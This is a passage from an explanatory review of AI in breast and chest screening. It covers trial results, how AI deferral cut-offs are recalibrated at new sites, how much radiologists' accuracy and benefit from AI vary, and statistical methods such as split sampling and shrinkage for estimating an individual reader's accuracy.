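The assumption was therefore wrong in both directions, though the error on the "normal" side seems to make little difference to cancer detection. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Cancer detection would then have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with the actual 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%.

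This calculation may make the AI look better than it is. Among examinations that the AI classed as normal, radiologists using the AI viewer found 1.3 cancers per 10,000, while those working without it found 2.3. The difference may mean little, because the numbers are small (20 and 25 cancers) and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. But if the "normal" tag made them look less carefully, the AI on its own would miss more than those 20 cancers. Radiologists also rejected some of the AI's warnings, and only two to three years of follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

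*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen in 2023. All of them had ordinary double reading, with the live AI as an extra check. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the radiologists had cleared. Senior readers recalled 55 of those, and 11 had cancer. To estimate labour savings, de Vries and colleagues simulated 17 arrangements in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a mammogram was normal. Even in these simulations, the AI again decided no case alone. The main arrangement would have found 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% fewer readings.

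A Spanish trial has since come closer to real deferral. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the trial's AI strategy classed low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist and sent the rest to two radiologists with AI support. Among 31,301 women, this reduced reading by 63.6% and found more cancers, although the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. But the same women also had ordinary double reading in parallel, according to the abstract at the Institut national du cancer, so none of them depended on the AI alone.

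| | What the AI did | Did it decide any case alone? | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | Change in reading work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chose one or two readers, marked findings | No | 5.0 and 6.4 | −44.2% |
| PRAIM | Tagged normals, warned about missed findings | No | 5.7 and 6.7 | −56.7%, simulated |
| GEMINI | Extra check; second reader in simulation | No | 9.7 and 10.7 | up to −31%, simulated |
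| Spanish trial | Closed low-risk cases, supported readers on the rest | Yes, but with double reading in parallel | 6.3 and 7.3 | −63.6% |

The MASAI figures in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review. The rows can't be used to rank the projects because the countries, screening intervals and comparison groups differ. None of the four projects compared a shared boundary with boundaries set for each reader.

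### What a new hospital has to refit

If the AI is locked, a hospital can refit only the rule around it, and it can use CoDoC's formula to see which part has to change. If only the frequency of disease differs, the hospital has to change λ but can keep the curves, because each curve describes either sick patients or healthy ones. If a miss still counts as much as 20 false alarms, a rise in prevalence from 1% to 2% raises λ from 0.17 to 0.29. If the scanners differ, the scores shift and the hospital has to refit all the curves. If the radiologists differ, the shares of patients they flag and clear change, even if the AI performs as before.

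Dvijotham and colleagues tried a full refit with an AI that had never seen data from the American screening centre where they tested it. The AI was clearly less accurate there. They refitted the deferral rule on 4,392 local cases and used about as many again to choose among versions. The refitted rule beat the centre's radiologists by either 6.9 points in sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2) or 3.2 points in specificity, and it cut human readings by 55%. They also report an improvement over both the AI and the radiologists after tuning on only 40 cases. Cancer was present in 1.6% of the local tuning cases, so 40 consecutive patients would include fewer than one cancer on average. To tune on so few, a hospital would have to pick out known cancers.

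Skipping the refit can lead to far too many recalls. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of a newer Google mammography AI at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, with no effect on patients. The researchers had set a cut-off for each of the two screening services involved, using images from around 2016. Within two weeks, they could see that the AI would recall 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After they reset the cut-offs, the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service but only to 10% at the second, still well outside their target of at most 2 percentage points above the human rate.

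The AI still told cancers from normal breasts as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data on a comparable definition of cancer. But its scores as a whole had shifted, so the old cut-off was in the wrong place. Equipment was probably part of the cause. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues found that the scores were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities, and suggested adding a calibration model to make cut-offs comparable between sites.

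They used the recall rate as their guide because nothing better was available after two weeks. It shows when the cut-off is too low, because the AI then flags far too many women, but it can't show missed cancers, which are the greater danger when an AI closes cases alone.

The vendor recommended recalibrating the AI before GEMINI began in Aberdeen, but the team could not do so because of time and paperwork, and used cut-offs from older local data instead. The AI then recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues suspect that either natural variation or a software update to the mammography machines caused the increase. They had all further changes to the machines paused until the study ended, but a hospital can't pause such changes indefinitely.

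Updates to the AI have the same effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared version 1.7 of a mammography AI, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads would fall by half, from 12.9% to 6.5%. This change is welcome, but a score of 10 can mean something different after an update, so a hospital needs to recheck its boundary each time.

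Some cut-offs were chosen without regard to the local radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, lists how each study chose its threshold. In a 2023 simulation by Dahlblom, for example, the AI closed every examination with a score up to 3 because that would remove about half of the total. A cut-off chosen this way fixes the workload without controlling accuracy.

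A proper local refit takes years. The London services found 73 cancers in 9,266 examinations. At that rate, a hospital would need about 31,000 examinations to collect 243 cancers, the number in CoDoC's British fitting set. Aberdeen, which screened 17,421 women in just over seven months, would need a little more than a year to reach that total. Interval cancers take another two or three years to appear, and any one radiologist will have read only a fraction of the cases.

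All these repairs assume that the AI still ranks cases correctly at the new site. Mammography systems seem to, but some newer kinds of model do not. In *Answer or Defer*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in ordinary language. They showed the models 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans and asked for an answer about tumours and a confidence from 0 to 100. For patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no confidence threshold brought any model's error rate down to 5% on the answers above it, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. With a 10% limit on errors, one model could answer for 24.4% of the slices and the others for at most 2.5%.

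The relation between confidence and accuracy also reversed between healthy volunteers and glioma patients. One model, Gemma-4-12B, gave an average confidence of about 97% when it answered "tumour" and about 90% when it answered "no tumour", whether or not it was right. Every "tumour" answer is wrong in healthy volunteers, so higher confidence went with more errors. In the glioma patients, "tumour" was the more reliable answer, so higher confidence went with fewer errors. These were fairly small models looking at isolated slices, and a specialised detector may do much better. But recalibration can't fix a bad ranking, because it changes the confidence values without reordering the cases. A hospital should therefore check the ranking on its own patients, both sick and healthy, before it spends a year collecting cases to place the boundary.

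## How much radiologists differ in accuracy and in benefit from AI

If a hospital already has a well-placed shared boundary, the benefit of setting a separate one for each radiologist depends on how much its radiologists differ in accuracy. The relevant measure is their accuracy without AI if deferred cases arrive without the AI's opinion, and their accuracy with AI if the opinion is included. Some radiologists gain more from the AI's help than others. The best evidence on both measures comes from one large experiment with chest X-rays. Breast-screening archives cover far more cases but mostly show how radiologists read without AI.

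### One experiment with 140 radiologists

The chest X-ray data come from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues that showed the value of contextual information. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the public version, Collab-CXR. It contains the answers of 227 radiologists on 324 past cases from Stanford, with and without AI and with and without the patient's clinical history. Each radiologist read only some of the cases. The AI model was trained on CheXpert, and its only input was the image. Most chest X-ray findings have no definitive test, so the reference standard is the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York.

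Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of these readers and the 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. They combined two designs. In the first, 107 radiologists from teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals, each read 60 different cases, half of them with AI. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 cases four times, once for each combination of with or without AI and with or without clinical history. Repeating the cases keeps differences in their difficulty from distorting the comparison between reading with and without AI. Readers may remember a film they have already seen, so the repeat readings were at least two weeks apart.

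Readers gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100, and Yu and colleagues measured how far it was from the panel's average. If the panel's average is 95 and the reader answers 80, the absolute error is 15. A reader's benefit from AI is the error without AI minus the error with AI, so a negative benefit means the AI made that reader less accurate.

| Across all 15 findings | Unaided, lowest to highest reader | Width of the middle half of readers | Change with AI, lowest to highest reader |
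|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.0% to 92.7% | 15.3 points | +1.9 to +11.8 points |
| Specificity | 81.5% to 99.2% | 4.0 points | −4.0 to +3.1 points |
| Absolute error (0–100 scale) | 6.083 to 14.175 | 1.951 | 1.295 worse to 1.440 better |

Sensitivity varied widely, from one reader who reported a fifth of the findings that the panel considered present to another who reported more than nine tenths. Some of this variation may reflect how readers use a probability slider, because calculating sensitivity requires converting each probability to a yes or no. The middle half of the readers differed much less, especially in specificity.

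With AI, estimated sensitivity rose for every reader, but specificity fell for some. AI reduced error little on average, because it helped some readers and hurt others. A change of 1.4 points is large for a reader whose unaided error is about 10. Readers differed more on the broad question of whether a film is abnormal at all, where AI raised one reader's error by 8.9 points and lowered another's by 5.6.

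### Experience did not show who would benefit

A hospital may not be able to predict these differences in benefit from a staff list. Yu and colleagues tried three characteristics from a survey that 136 of the readers completed: years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. To see what a perfect predictor could achieve, they first split the readers at the median benefit. The upper half gained 0.47 points on average and the lower half lost 0.36, a gap of 0.83. (Their significance test for this gap proves little, since any numbers sorted into a top and a bottom half will differ.) They then combined the three characteristics in a model and used it to predict the benefit of readers it had not been fitted to. The readers predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less gained 0.09.

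None of the characteristics predicted benefit from AI on its own either, although the results don't exclude a useful effect. Radiologists with up to six years of experience gained 0.20 points, and the others gained nothing. The published p-value of 0.38 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.25 to 0.67 for this difference, and the upper end is most of the difference a perfect predictor would find. So experience might matter for groups of radiologists, but a hospital couldn't use these results to sort individuals by experience.

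The AI's accuracy on a case was a much better predictor of benefit. When the AI was within 20 points of the panel, its help reduced readers' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, readers' error rose by 16.8 points, evidently because they followed some of its bad advice.

### Regression to the mean

Most of the apparent relationship between radiologists' unaided error and their benefit from AI was false. In a simple analysis of these data, each extra point of unaided error went with 0.31 points of extra benefit, which appeared to confirm the expectation that weaker readers have more to gain.

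Suppose all radiologists were equally good and the AI had no effect on anyone. Some would still do badly on the films they read without AI, because they got hard ones or had a lapse of attention. Their luck on the films with AI would probably be closer to average, so they would appear to have benefited. Radiologists who had been lucky without AI would appear to have been harmed. This effect, called regression to the mean, creates a false correlation between unaided error and benefit from AI. Benefit is the unaided error minus the error with AI, so bad luck that raises the unaided error also raises the apparent benefit.

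Split sampling prevents this by using different films for the two measurements. To study the benefit on film 7, Yu and colleagues measured the reader's unaided error on all the other films, and did the same for each film in turn. Bad luck on film 7 can then affect the measured benefit but not the measure of skill. With this method, the 0.31 points fell to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

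The algebra is short. Let *u* be a reader's measured unaided error, made up of the true value *u*\* and noise *e*, and let *a*\* be the true error with AI. The simple analysis estimates

[Cov(*u*\* − *a*\*, *u*\*) + Var(*e*)] / [Var(*u*\*) + Var(*e*)].

Split sampling removes the Var(*e*) in the numerator, which produces the false correlation. It leaves the Var(*e*) in the denominator, which makes any real relationship look too weak, so Yu and colleagues corrected for that separately. The correction raised the slope only from 0.066 to 0.077.

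### How much of the spread is noise

The same formula gives the share of the raw spread in unaided error that comes from noise. This share, Var(*e*) divided by the total variance, equals the simple slope minus the split-sample slope. Using the slopes in the supplement to *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, it is 0.309 − 0.066, or about 24%. The separate correction implies only 14%. The 24% figure is probably closer, because the corrected slopes for benefit and for error with AI should add up to 1, but they add up to only 0.83 for all findings together.

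The share of the variance that is noise varies widely between findings. For "abnormal", it is about 15% by either method. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it is 65% to 70%, so ranking these readers by their skill at atelectasis would mostly rank them by luck. Positive cases were scarce. The prevalences of the 15 findings add up to 0.93 positive answers per film, so a reader's 30 unaided films contain only about 28 positives across all the findings.

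A reader's measured benefit from AI is noisier than their unaided error because it is the difference between two noisy averages. If both averages contain the same amount of independent noise and readers' values follow bell curves, the published ranges suggest that noise accounts for more than half of the raw variance in benefit. Yu and colleagues had already adjusted those ranges for noise by pulling each reader's result toward the group average (shrinkage). The real differences between readers are therefore smaller than the raw scores suggest, but not zero.

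Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were usually still more accurate with it. Each extra point of unaided error was associated with 0.75 points of extra error with AI. Measuring unaided accuracy therefore helps a hospital estimate accuracy with AI, but it does little to identify who will benefit from AI.

Skill and benefit may still be weakly linked. For the finding "abnormal", readers whose unaided error was 10 points higher gained about 1.8 points more from AI. This result remains significant in Yu and colleagues' supplement after correction for testing 15 findings (p = 0.038), although they treat unaided error as a poor predictor of benefit for every finding.

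In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyzed all 227 readers, scoring their answers as right or wrong and again using split sampling. AI raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Lower unaided accuracy alone was not quite a statistically significant predictor of a larger gain (p = 0.052), but it became one when Martin controlled for calibration, measured here as the gap between a reader's average confidence and actual accuracy. Among equally calibrated readers, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI. Better-calibrated readers also gained more than equally accurate readers with worse calibration.

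That is plausible, since readers who know how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to follow the AI. But Martin had not registered the analysis in advance, and a different measure of calibration showed no clear link. Neither link was significant in a subsample of 140 readers that may be the group Yu and colleagues studied. In one of the three designs, the reading with AI was always a second look at the same film, so part of the gain may come from looking twice. A measure of self-knowledge might eventually help hospitals decide who should see AI advice, but the evidence is still too weak to use for setting anyone's deferral boundary.

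### Trainees and consultants

Studies that group readers by seniority often report that juniors benefit most from AI, which seems to contradict Yu and colleagues. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, asked 17 radiologists in Singapore to read 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer, first without AI and then, after a month's break, again with it.

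| | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Gain in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | 4.7 (1.9 to 7.1) |
| 4 senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | 8.7 (4.5 to 13) |
| 4 consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | 2.0 (−1.9 to 6.4) |

Specificity held steady or rose in all three groups. The gains for residents were significant and the gain for consultants was not, but that doesn't show the groups differ. The intervals for junior residents and consultants overlap heavily, and with four people in a group, one unusual reader can change the average a lot. No group's AUROC improved significantly. Everyone read without AI first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

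Goh and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as a reason for the juniors' larger gains. That seems unlikely, because they grouped readers by job title rather than by scores on the unaided films, so bad luck on those films can't have put anyone in the junior group.

Deferral depends more directly on who is right when a reader and the AI disagree. The AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants, 63% of those with senior residents and 67% of those with junior residents. Half the women in the set had cancer, so we can learn little from these percentages about ordinary screening. Still, they suggest that a rule that treats consultants and junior residents alike would ignore useful information.

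Studies disagree on how the benefit from AI varies with seniority. *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2024) reports on 111 radiologists who read 50 chest X-rays alone and then 50 others with AI. The average score rose by 20 points for junior radiologists, 25 for intermediate and 17 for senior. The juniors' gain was larger than the seniors', but it was the only one that was not statistically significant. The second set of X-rays may have been easier, which would have raised everyone's score.

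These results can be reconciled with those of Yu and colleagues. The Singapore study compared trainees with consultants, a bigger contrast than one between working radiologists with more or less than six years of experience. Its AI was also clearly more accurate than the residents, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.84 and 0.85, so they had much to gain from following it. And group averages can differ even when job title is a poor guide to how much an individual will benefit. For example, junior readers might gain 5 points on average and senior readers 2, while individuals in both groups range from a loss of 5 to a gain of 12.

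Some developers still set the AI's weight by the clinician's seniority. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* (2026) describes a system that averages its own probability with the clinician's confidence, giving the AI a weight of 0.7 for junior clinicians and 0.5 for senior ones. On one external dataset, juniors working alone were right 90.1% of the time and seniors 96.8%, so it makes sense to give the AI more weight for juniors as a group. But a junior who was as accurate as the seniors would still get the wrong weight, and the system has no way to detect the error.

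### What breast screening gains from matching readers

Radiologists who read mammograms leave a much longer record of their work than any experiment can produce. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) uses 3.2 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway to examine whether screening programmes should choose which radiologists to pair. The study did not involve AI, but it is a good test of how much a programme can gain just from knowing how its radiologists perform.

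An archive shows only what two radiologists thought of each mammogram. To compare other pairings, Gommers and colleagues needed to know what everyone else would have said, so they built a model with one number for each reader, *r*, and one for each case, *C*:

chance that the reader flags the case = e^(*r* + *C*) / (1 + e^(*r* + *C*)).

A reader with an *r* of −3 flags an average normal mammogram (*C* = 0) 4.7% of the time, and a deceptive one with a *C* of 2 about 27% of the time. The model has separate numbers for women with and without cancer, so a reader can be good at finding cancers and poor at clearing healthy women. The values of *C* follow a bell curve, and the researchers had to estimate its width. This is possible from how often readers disagree, but not from how often each reader flags cases. If cases vary a lot, two readers tend to make mistakes on the same ones and so disagree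 less.

The model reproduced each reader's rates closely, with correlations of at least 0.969. It was worse at predicting how often two readers disagree about a cancer (correlations of 0.53 to 0.73), partly because each pair had seen so few cancers. It also does not account for specialisation, such as a reader who is good at calcifications but bad at masses.

Gommers and colleagues then simulated 365 days of screening, with 16 readers a day and 4,000 examinations. They paired readers in seven ways: at random, or by similar or opposite values of sensitivity, false-positive rate, or a combination of the two. A pair counted as flagging a mammogram if either reader did.

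| | Sweden | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women flagged, random pairs | 4.74% | 5.76% | 8.30% |
| Healthy women flagged, pairs with similar false-positive rates | 4.50% | 5.51% | 8.03% |
| Cancers flagged, random pairs | 67.95% | 85.38% | 80.66% |
| Cancers flagged, pairs with similar false-positive rates | 66.81% | 85.42% | 80.30% |
| Cancers flagged, pairs with similar sensitivity | 64.72% | 81.23% | 78.83% |

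Only pairing readers with similar false-positive rates helped. Two readers who both flag many women tend to flag many of the same healthy women, and each of those women needs only one discussion. Pairing readers with similar sensitivity does harm because two highly sensitive readers tend to find the same tumours, while two less sensitive readers tend to miss the same ones.

The gain was small. In Sweden, false flags fell by about 5%, but a flag only refers the case to a discussion or a third reader, and most of the avoided flags would not have led to a recall. The share of Swedish cancers flagged also fell by 1.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If that fall is real, the programme would miss one extra cancer at this stage for about every 42 false flags avoided. Having two readers instead of one raised the share of cancers flagged by 7 to 11 percentage points, so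 having a second reader matters far more than which person it is.

Pairing is a weak way to use knowledge about readers, though, because everyone still reads the same number of cases. A deferral rule can change which cases a reader gets. Gommers and colleagues suggest a similar approach for programmes where AI replaces one reader, adjusting the AI's settings to the performance of the human it works with, but they did not test it. Paul Chang, a radiologist at the University of Chicago, similarly told Orenstein (2024), in *Proceed With Caution*, that he would want an AI that restrains him if he tends to flag too much and pushes him to flag more if he flags too little.

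### What the differences are worth

The screening data also show that readers who find more cancers tend to raise more false alarms. Part of the spread in sensitivity therefore comes from how readily readers flag a possible cancer, not from how skilled they are. The two readers in the earlier example with 1,000 chest films differed in this way. One flagged films freely and the other rarely, but their errors did almost the same total harm.

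Yet the two readers need different deferral rules. On the same assumptions as before, the cautious reader should get films with a disease probability between 0.4% and 13.7%, and the other reader should get those between 1.1% and 28.6%. The cautious reader rarely raises a false alarm, so it makes sense for her to check films that the AI rates as almost certainly normal. But she misses too much disease to be trusted to clear films that it rates as suspicious. An overall score would not show this difference, even if it weighed misses properly.

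For most readers, though, a personal boundary would change little. By the earlier arithmetic, a reader *d* points from the average loses *d*²/100 percentage points of accuracy under a shared boundary. In the chest X-ray experiment, about 94% of answers concerned findings that were absent, so overall accuracy depended mostly on specificity, and the middle half of readers were within 4 points of each other. A reader at the edge of that group, 2 points from the average, would lose one correct answer in 2,500. The least specific reader, roughly 10 points below average, would lose about one in 100. These figures count a miss and a false alarm equally. Weighting misses more heavily would make the wide spread in sensitivity matter more, which would strengthen the case for personal rules.

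Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the senior researchers on the study by Yu and colleagues, told Orenstein that the best way to decide who should use an AI may be to test each radiologist with that particular AI. Raym Geis, a radiologist in Colorado, replied that hospitals already struggle to monitor an AI for a whole institution, and that doing it for each person "isn't a feasible recommendation at this point". He is probably right about readers near the average, but a hospital has to look at radiologists' reads to find the unusual ones, because title and years of service don't identify them.

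## How many cases it takes to learn one radiologist's accuracy

A hospital that looks for its unusual radiologists soon runs short of cases. Suppose a new reader gets 16 of 20 films right. That is 80%, but a reader whose true accuracy is 70% or 90% could easily get the same score. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with a score. If a share *p* of *n* answers is right, the ends of the 95% interval are

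[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

For 16 out of 20, this gives 58% to 92%. In the earlier example of readers A and B, the best boundary for B was 80% and the shared boundary was 87.5%. Both are inside this range, so 20 films can't show whether the new reader is like B or like the average.

The table shows how slowly extra films help. As before, it assumes an AI whose confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100% and a reader who is equally accurate on every film.

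| Films read | Right | 95% interval for accuracy | Share of films the AI should defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 17% to 84% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 42% to 73% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 52% to 67% |

A hospital would need about 170 films to have an 80% chance of showing that a reader like B differs from an average of 87.5%.

Sensitivity takes much longer to measure in screening, because only women with cancer count towards it. At 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a reader needs about 3,300 routine reads to encounter 20 cancers, and the interval for her sensitivity is still as wide as the one in the first row of the table. A hundred cancers would take nearly 17,000 reads, which is more than nine years' work for the average American reader, who interprets 1,777 screening mammograms a year.

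That average comes from Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*. They calculated that it takes 2,770 reads to be 95% confident that a physician with the median American cancer detection rate, 4.4 per 1,000, is above the tenth percentile, 2.4 per 1,000. A similar calculation for the recall rate required only 120 reads, because recalls are common. At their own hospital, two of four physicians fell below the detection threshold in one of three years, yet all four were clearly above it when the three years were combined. A hospital that reset its boundaries every year from raw detection rates would have changed those two physicians' boundaries without good reason.

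### Pulling the estimate toward the group

The hospital has more to go on than 20 answers, because it also knows roughly how accurate other radiologists are. Shrinkage combines the two. A common version is the beta-binomial model, which assumes that readers' true accuracies follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) and that each reader's score varies around the true value by chance. The group average then works like a stock of extra cases. If the average *m* is worth *k* cases and the reader gets *c* out of *n* right, the estimate of her accuracy is

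(*k* × *m* + *c*) / (*k* + *n*).

Suppose the group average is 87.5% and is given the weight of 40 cases. It then counts as 35 right answers out of 40, and adding the new reader's 16 out of 20 gives 51 out of 60, or 85.0%. If the average is given the weight of only 10 cases, the total is 24.75 out of 30, or 82.5%. The estimate is also her deferral boundary, so lowering it from 87.5% to 85.0% or 82.5% reduces the share of films she receives from 75% to 70% or 65%, respectively. Using her raw score of 80% would reduce that share to 60%.

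The spread of the group sets *k*. If *s* is the standard deviation of the readers' true accuracies, then

*k* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1.

If radiologists' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, the group average carries as much weight as 40 cases (*k* = 40). With a standard deviation of 10 points, *k* is 10. With one of only 2 points, *k* is about 270, and a score of 16 out of 20 lowers a radiologist's estimated accuracy only to 87.0%. Raw scores vary more than true accuracies, so the hospital first has to subtract the variance expected from chance. Otherwise it will set *k* too low and give small samples too much weight.

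As calculated earlier, a boundary *d* points from the right place lowers accuracy by *d*²/100 percentage points. The losses below are averages over many readers with 20 films each.

| Accuracy lost, in percentage points, if the boundary comes from | Readers differ by 5.2 points | Readers differ by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| The group average alone | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Each reader's raw score | 0.53 | 0.50 |
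| The shrunken estimate | 0.18 | 0.33 |

In the more uniform group, raw scores double the loss compared with keeping one boundary for everyone. Shrinkage is the best of the three methods in both groups, but in the uniform group it saves only about one film in 1,100 compared with the shared boundary. Small context sets work best where readers differ a lot, which is also where personal boundaries are most needed. There, 20 films recover two thirds of what the shared boundary loses.

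Researchers who compare doctors use a related measure called reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between doctors. In this model it equals *n*/(*n* + *k*). *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* treats 0.4 to 0.7 as acceptable and anything higher as high. With twenty films, reliability is 0.33 in the uniform group and 0.67 in the varied one. Reaching 0.7 would take about 93 films in the uniform group and about 23 in the varied one.

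Shrinkage has good precedent in other parts of medicine. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators*, on sepsis care in German hospitals, cites evidence that shrunken rates predict future performance better than conventional estimates. In *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy*, shrinkage moved the estimates for small kidney centres most and often hardly changed those for large ones, as expected.

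The method assumes that the new reader is, as far as anyone knows, a typical member of the group. Zhao, Lee and Barnes (2010), in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings*, warn that shrinkage can mislead when this is untrue. The stand-in from the first section mostly reads knees and shoulders, so pulling her score toward an average of chest specialists would make her look better than she is, and the tool would send her too many chest films. The hospital should instead use an average for general radiologists, if it has one, or give the specialists' average less weight.

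### Accuracy on each finding

Splitting the cases by finding makes the shortage worse, because positive films are scarce for most findings. Even for one finding, a context set with ten positive and ten negative films gives little information about how often a radiologist misses the finding or reports it when it is absent. If a reader detects 8 of the 10 positives, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity is 49% to 94%.

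A model can partly make up for this by using the reader's results on other findings. Suppose the new reader's 20 films all concerned fluid, her shrunken estimate is 85.0%, or 2.5 points below average, and the hospital has no record of her reading fractures. If accuracy on the two findings has a correlation of 0.8 across radiologists, with the same average and spread for each, the best guess for fractures is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points below average, or 85.5%. With no correlation, the guess stays at the average of 87.5%. Readers C and D in the earlier example had opposite strengths, so a model that assumed a positive correlation would move their estimates in the wrong direction until it had enough of their fracture readings.

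Other readers' answers also help in judging a radiologist's accuracy, because they show how hard the films were. A score of 16 out of 20 is good if most radiologists get 14 of the same films right, and poor if they get 18. The model that Gommers and colleagues used to study pairing separates readers' skill from the difficulty of the cases in this way, but it still needs enough data, and they had to exclude pairs of readers with fewer than 17 positive reads.

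### Past reports and missing answers

Past reports are a natural source for a context set because they already exist and record how the reader works under ordinary conditions. But a report shows only what the reader decided, and the hospital also has to know whether that decision was correct. If the reader recalled the woman, further tests usually settle this within weeks, but if the reader cleared her, the answer may come years later, when a cancer appears or the next screening finds nothing. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) write in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* that most American facilities can't link their mammograms to cancer registries to find the missed cases.

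Leaving out late cancers can greatly overstate a reader's sensitivity. In the Norwegian data that Gommers and colleagues used, screening found 5.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and another 1.8 appeared before the next round. The average reader flagged 70.2% of all these cancers, or about 5.3 per 1,000. If a hospital counted only the cancers found by screening, it could estimate the same reader's sensitivity to be as high as 92%. It would then let her clear films that should have gone to someone else or stayed with the AI.

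Double reading offers a quicker check, because it reveals the cancers that one reader missed and the other caught. Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography*, used this measure for 536 readers in England. This measure can't reveal cancers that both readers missed, and it depends on the partner. If two readers are equally good, the one whose partner catches more cancers will appear to miss more. A hospital that uses this measure to set boundaries should therefore adjust for each reader's partners.

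By the time follow-up is complete, the reader's accuracy may have improved or declined. In the National Academies' *Workshop Summary*, a participant named Monsees sensibly suggests using test sets to measure sensitivity and routine audit to measure specificity. This fits the finding that Burnside and colleagues needed thousands of reads to judge cancer detection but only 120 to judge recalls.

### Whether test sets predict clinical performance

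A test set is a collection of past cases with known answers, usually with a far higher rate of disease than ordinary practice. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical Australian set as 60 cases, about 20 of them with cancer. A radiologist can therefore see as many cancers in one set as in 3,300 routine reads. But the results are useful for setting a deferral rule only if radiologists who do well on the test also do well in the clinic.

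Miglioretti and colleagues gave 83 American radiologists test sets of about 110 mammograms and compared the results with their clinical records. Across all the sets, the correlation between the two was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither differed significantly from zero. For sets with only 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, the correlation for sensitivity was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69). For sets with 30 cancers, it was close to zero.

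Chance explains some of this weakness. Each radiologist's clinical sensitivity was measured on an average of 26 cancers over three years, so the standard error was about 7 percentage points at the average sensitivity of 87%. If half the variance in each score were noise, even a perfect correlation between true skills would be measured as 0.5. The difference between the kinds of test set may also be partly due to chance, because only 11 and 15 radiologists contributed to the sensitivity results for the two sets with 30 cancers. Hard cases still make sense as a test, because a cancer that everyone sees can't distinguish good readers from poor ones.

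Studies with more readers have not found a much stronger link between test and clinical performance. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 between cancers missed in the clinic and cancers missed in the British test scheme PERFORMS. That accounts for only about 5% of the variation between readers, though they conclude that the test accurately reflects real performance. Miglioretti and colleagues review three smaller studies, which found moderate correlations for some measures and none for others. The studies also differed on whether sensitivity or specificity was more predictable.

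A hospital can still use a weak test if it shrinks the result toward the average, and the weaker the test, the more it should shrink it. Suppose clinical scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a reader scores one standard deviation below average on the test. If the correlation between test and clinical scores is 0.46, the hospital should expect her to be 2.3 points below average in the clinic. If it is 0.23, the hospital should expect only about 1 point. Either way, her deferral boundary should move much less than the unadjusted test score suggests.

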